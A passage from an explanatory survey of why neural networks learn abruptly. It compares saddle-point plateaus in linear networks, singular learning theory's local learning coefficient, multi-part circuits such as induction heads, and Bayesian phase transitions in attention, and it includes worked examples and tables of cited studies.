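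The same development in attention can be abrupt in one model and gradual in another. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three language models with about a billion active parameters each. In OLMo, attention heads began to concentrate on the first token of the text in a sharp transition that was half complete after 264 billion training tokens. The change was gradual in OLMoE, which was trained on the same data but sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. It was also gradual in Pythia, which has a conventional design but different training data. Three models are too few to separate the effects of design, training data and other possible causes.

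| Assumption | Practice in large models | Likely effect on plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny starting weights | Random weights of ordinary size | Shortens them, and removes them if the weights are large enough |
| Layers of equal size | Layers often differ | A small imbalance shortens them; a large one removes them in linear networks |
| Exact gradient | Batches of examples | Delays the steps but keeps their order |
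| Gradient descent | Adam | Shortens them; the order depends on how modes line up with weights |
| Gradient descent | Muon | Removes them in noise-free theory; noise can restore the order |
| Very small steps | Larger steps, reduced late in training | Shortens them, and can hide progress until the steps shrink |
| Squared error | Cross-entropy | Keeps the wait but blurs the end of each step |
| Whitened inputs | Correlated inputs of unequal size | Keeps the steps but can blur them |
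| No normalization | Normalization throughout | Depends on its position; no direct measurements |
| No residual connections | Residual connections around every part | Makes the wait in a deep network more like that in a shallow one |

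## What other explanations of abrupt learning are there?

Besides slow escape from a saddle point, researchers have attributed abrupt learning to artefacts of scoring, differences in how often text requires each skill, and targets in which some inputs stay hidden until the model has found others. Three further explanations concern the shape of the loss around the current weights, the parts that an ability needs, and how much data it takes before a new solution becomes the best one.

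### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning, which gives every possible set of weights a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive, rather than moving a single set of weights through training. A region of weight space becomes probable if it has low loss and contains many nearly equivalent settings. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property.

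Consider all the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Two examples with a single weight w show what this means:

- If the loss is w², the settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 makes this range ten times narrower.
- If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks as ε^¼, so λ is ¼. Dividing ε by 100 makes the range only about three times narrower.

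At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. If the weights can move without raising the loss much, λ is smaller, and theorists call the minimum more degenerate. The a-times-b network has two weights, but its minima form the curve ab = s, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

After n examples, the probability of a region is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ ln n

and L is the average loss at the region's minimum. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 50. With 100 examples, F is 96 for A and 270 for B, so A is far more probable. The two regions become equally probable at about 3,230 examples. Within roughly a hundred examples around that point, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B. Bayesian learning can therefore be abrupt without a saddle point or small starting weights.

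If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ is favored as n grows. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity.

#### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two models. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression.

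For each saved copy, they let the weights wander randomly near their saved values and recorded the average rise in loss, which is smaller where the landscape is more degenerate. They then divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ briefly levelled off, and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Model | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What changed in the model |
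|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads began to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads formed |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |
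| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples in the context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, while more normalization weights fell to zero |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing significant found |

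The third and fourth stages of the regression model's training barely show in the loss, which fell by 0.12 over 280,000 steps while λ fell by 56. Many of the weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, so the model read its answer from only a few directions. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ. They don't know why λ also fell slightly in the third stage of the language model.

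Unlike the theory, deep linear networks do not account for these falls in λ. Each new mode in a linear network constrains more of the weights, so λ should rise or stay the same at every step. The exact solution has no stage in which the loss barely changes while the model becomes simpler.

The study also found hidden progress like that in linear networks. During the language model's second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably.

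Other random seeds gave similar stages, but the evidence is still preliminary. Both models are tiny, and Hoogland and colleagues didn't test whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in ability. λ is also strictly defined only at a minimum, but they estimated it while the weights were still changing. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that researchers have since estimated λ in large networks. But according to Barez and colleagues, they have only matched changes in λ to known transitions after the fact, and nobody has yet used it to predict one.

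#### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to stochastic gradient descent. Its supporters have several replies. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders (networks that compress and then reconstruct their input), in which both kinds of learning jumped between solutions and the estimated λ changed suddenly. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the surroundings of each point on the training path as a separate Bayesian model. On this reading, λ describes the network's current position, regardless of how it got there.

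*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a form of gradient descent with added noise. Where the loss is already zero, the noise pulls the weights towards more degenerate regions. A similar pull could explain why λ fell in the regression model while the loss hardly changed, but the paper leaves open whether the result holds for weights that are only close to a minimum. The result doesn't explain why a network leaves a plateau.

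### Abilities that need several parts

Researchers who study circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, offer a more concrete explanation. An ability may need several parts that are useless alone, so each part gets little training signal until the others have begun to work. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, builds on Jermyn and Shlegeris's toy model of this idea.

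In the simplest version, two vectors x and y have to multiply out to a target matrix with entries s·p_i·q_j, where p and q are fixed vectors of length 1. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, gradient flow gives

dx/dt = s(q·y)p − |y|²x
dy/dt = s(p·x)q − |x|²y

The first term makes x grow along p, at a rate set by how far y already extends along q. The second term shrinks all of x, including the parts that point the wrong way. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to p and q, so shrinking dominates at first. The loss falls as the wrong parts disappear, then levels off. Once only the components a = x·p and b = y·q remain, the equations reduce to those of the a-times-b problem.

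The mechanism is therefore the same as in a deep linear network. But the target has only one mode, so there is no sequence of modes learned in order of singular value. The plateau exists because the parts multiply each other, and the parts could be steps in a circuit instead of layers.

When abilities need different numbers of parts, the network can learn a weaker ability before a stronger one. Suppose one ability has strength 1 and needs two parts, while another has strength 4 and needs three. If every part starts at 0.01, the earlier formulas give half-times of about 4.6 for the weaker ability and 25 for the stronger one.

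#### Supplying the parts of an induction head

Singh and colleagues looked for such parts in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then a third character that matched one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. From the first step of training, they fixed some activations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the model learn the rest.

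| What the researchers supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
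| The first layer and matching the characters | A smooth exponential decline |

They concluded that the transition depends mainly on the first layer's contribution, the matching of characters, and the copying of labels. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy.

The division also explained changes in timing. More kinds of character delayed the full transition by slowing only the matching, while more labels delayed it by slowing only the copying. These two delays would look the same in a single mode strength.

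The circuit also had spare capacity. Without its strongest induction head, the trained model still answered about 98% of questions correctly. Models with only one working head in the second layer also learned the task, but later, so extra heads shortened the plateau, as they do in linear attention.

Supplying one factor of a two-factor product should also remove the plateau in a deep linear network. The experiment is therefore good evidence for multiplication, which both accounts share, but not for one account over the other. The accounts differ on how learning one ability affects another. If two abilities share a part, learning the first should speed up learning the second, whereas the modes in the deep linear network's exact solution develop independently.

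*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an example of strategies that share parts. A transformer first learned to use its context, then replaced this strategy with one that relied more on information stored in its weights. A toy model reproduced this rise and fall by treating each strategy as a product of parts, some of which both strategies used. In the exact solution for deep linear networks, a mode that starts below its target only grows, so an ability can't appear and then fade.

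### When more data changes the best solution

*Phase Transitions in Attention*, by Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, presents a Bayesian theory that calculates which attention pattern the data favour "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it". In this theory, a transition happens when extra data make a different pattern the best one.

In physics, a first-order transition is a jump, as when water freezes. A second-order transition is continuous but has a definite starting point, as when a magnet loses the last of its magnetism at a critical temperature. Two simplified formulas show the difference. Let c be how strongly attention favours the previous token, let p be the amount of data divided by the amount at the transition, and suppose the best solution has the lowest cost S:

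Second-order: S = (1 − p)c² + c⁴
First-order: S = c²((c − 1)² + 1 − p)

With both formulas, the best value of c is 0 while p is below 1. With the second-order formula, the best value then rises smoothly, to 0.07 at p = 1.01 and 0.5 at p = 1.5. With the first-order formula, it jumps to about 1 as soon as p passes 1, but c = 0 remains a local minimum until p reaches 2, so gradient descent could stay there even though a better solution exists.

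Lavie and colleagues applied their theory to a task in which each output had to repeat the previous token of the input, which is what the first half of an induction head does. For softmax attention, they found a first-order transition at about 300 training sequences. The best pattern jumped from equal attention over all tokens to copying, and the loss dropped sharply.

For linear attention, the first change was a second-order transition from no useful attention to equal attention, at a smaller amount of data. With more data, the pattern shifted gradually towards copying. Physicists call such a gradual change a crossover.

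Networks trained with Adam closely matched these predictions. All the softmax runs reached the best solution. Some of the linear runs may have settled in worse minima, so the researchers reported only the linear runs that reached the best one.

The theory covers a single head in a single layer and relies on the limit of a very large model. Each point on its curves is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the jump is a difference between finished networks, and the theory doesn't predict how long a plateau lasts within one run. In pretraining, a model sees new text at almost every step, so data and time increase together and the two explanations are hard to separate.

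The Bayesian theory and the deep linear model make different predictions about training for longer on the same small dataset. If the dataset is below the threshold, the Bayesian theory predicts that copying won't become the best solution however long training lasts. A deep linear network eventually learns every mode in its training data, and smaller starting weights only delay this.

One prediction doesn't obviously match language models. With the other quantities in the theory held fixed, the softmax threshold grows with sequence length L roughly as L(ln L)², so a network should need more sequences when they are longer. But the formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that language models form induction heads after fewer sequences when each is longer. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because the theory counts distinct sequences in a network trained to completion, while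 the formula describes when induction heads begin to form.

Lavie and colleagues also conclude that no observable quantity gives advance warning of a first-order transition. Their conclusion is about how the best solution changes as the amount of data grows, so a single training run can still show early signs. For example, the heads in Hoogland and colleagues' language model began to connect before their attention patterns changed.

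### Should theorists solve linear models first?

In their 2025 position paper, Nam and colleagues urge researchers to prioritize the layered structure of networks over activation functions until the explanatory power of layered structure has been fully explored. Their central idea is that the size of one layer's weights determines how fast the other layers learn, as in the a-times-b problem. They use this idea to explain emergence, the difference between lazy and rich training, grokking, and neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal vectors for each class gather around a single point.

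Nam and colleagues' best example is grokking, which they treat as a late switch from lazy to rich training. Researchers at first linked it to special properties of arithmetic tasks. Scaling down a network's output pushes it towards rich training from the start, and in experiments that Nam and colleagues cite, this removed the delay in generalization on both modular addition and handwritten digits.

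They also acknowledge the main objection, that some phenomena may require nonlinear activations. They reply that linear models have already explained more than people expected, so the limits of these models remain unknown. They suggest adding nonlinearity later, as a small correction to a solved linear model.

That reply is weaker for tasks where the limits of linear models are already clear. A linear network gets no signal from two-bit parity, so the "correction" would have to account for everything the network learns. The call to explore linear models fully also includes no criterion for when to stop. But it is sensible advice for a new phenomenon, because if a linear model reproduces the phenomenon, nonlinear activation functions aren't necessary for it.

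Simon and colleagues also value linear models, and cite Nam and colleagues on how many features of deep learning these models retain. But they consider developing solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights an important open problem. They say each existing model of this type captures only part of nonlinear learning, and "no unified framework has emerged". They also want theorists to state where a theory stops applying. The two groups disagree mainly about what to study next rather than about what the linear theory has shown.

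Lavie and colleagues also criticise the study of training times, arguing that the time a change takes can't be used to tell whether it is a true phase transition or a fast crossover. This is correct, but training times still matter for explaining plateaus, because the best solution doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts.

### Which accounts are compatible?

The circuit account and the linear theory share a mechanism but differ on what sets the order of learning. Singular learning theory can be compatible with both. Hoogland and colleagues cite deep linear networks as a case where learning in stages is already understood, and suggest that degeneracy could extend this understanding to transformers. The theory of copy heads is close to singular learning theory, since both involve a tradeoff between how well a solution fits and how many weight settings produce it.

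The real competition is between accounts in which training is slow to reach a better solution and accounts in which that solution isn't yet better. They predict different results for the same experiment:

| Change to training | Deep linear network | Circuit with several parts | Bayesian accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from smaller weights | Longer wait | Longer wait, especially with many parts | Same amount of data needed |
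| First teach another ability that shares a part | No effect | Shorter wait | No effect on which solution is best |
| Repeat a small dataset for longer | The ability eventually appears | The ability eventually appears | The ability stays absent below the threshold |

Grokking provides a partial test. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) compares the values of λ for lazy and rich solutions, and attributes grokking to the advantage that a smaller λ gives a solution as data increase. That could explain why the network ends up with the solution that generalizes. But the experiments that Nam and colleagues cite removed the delay by changing the scale of the network's output, which favours slow training as the explanation of the delay.
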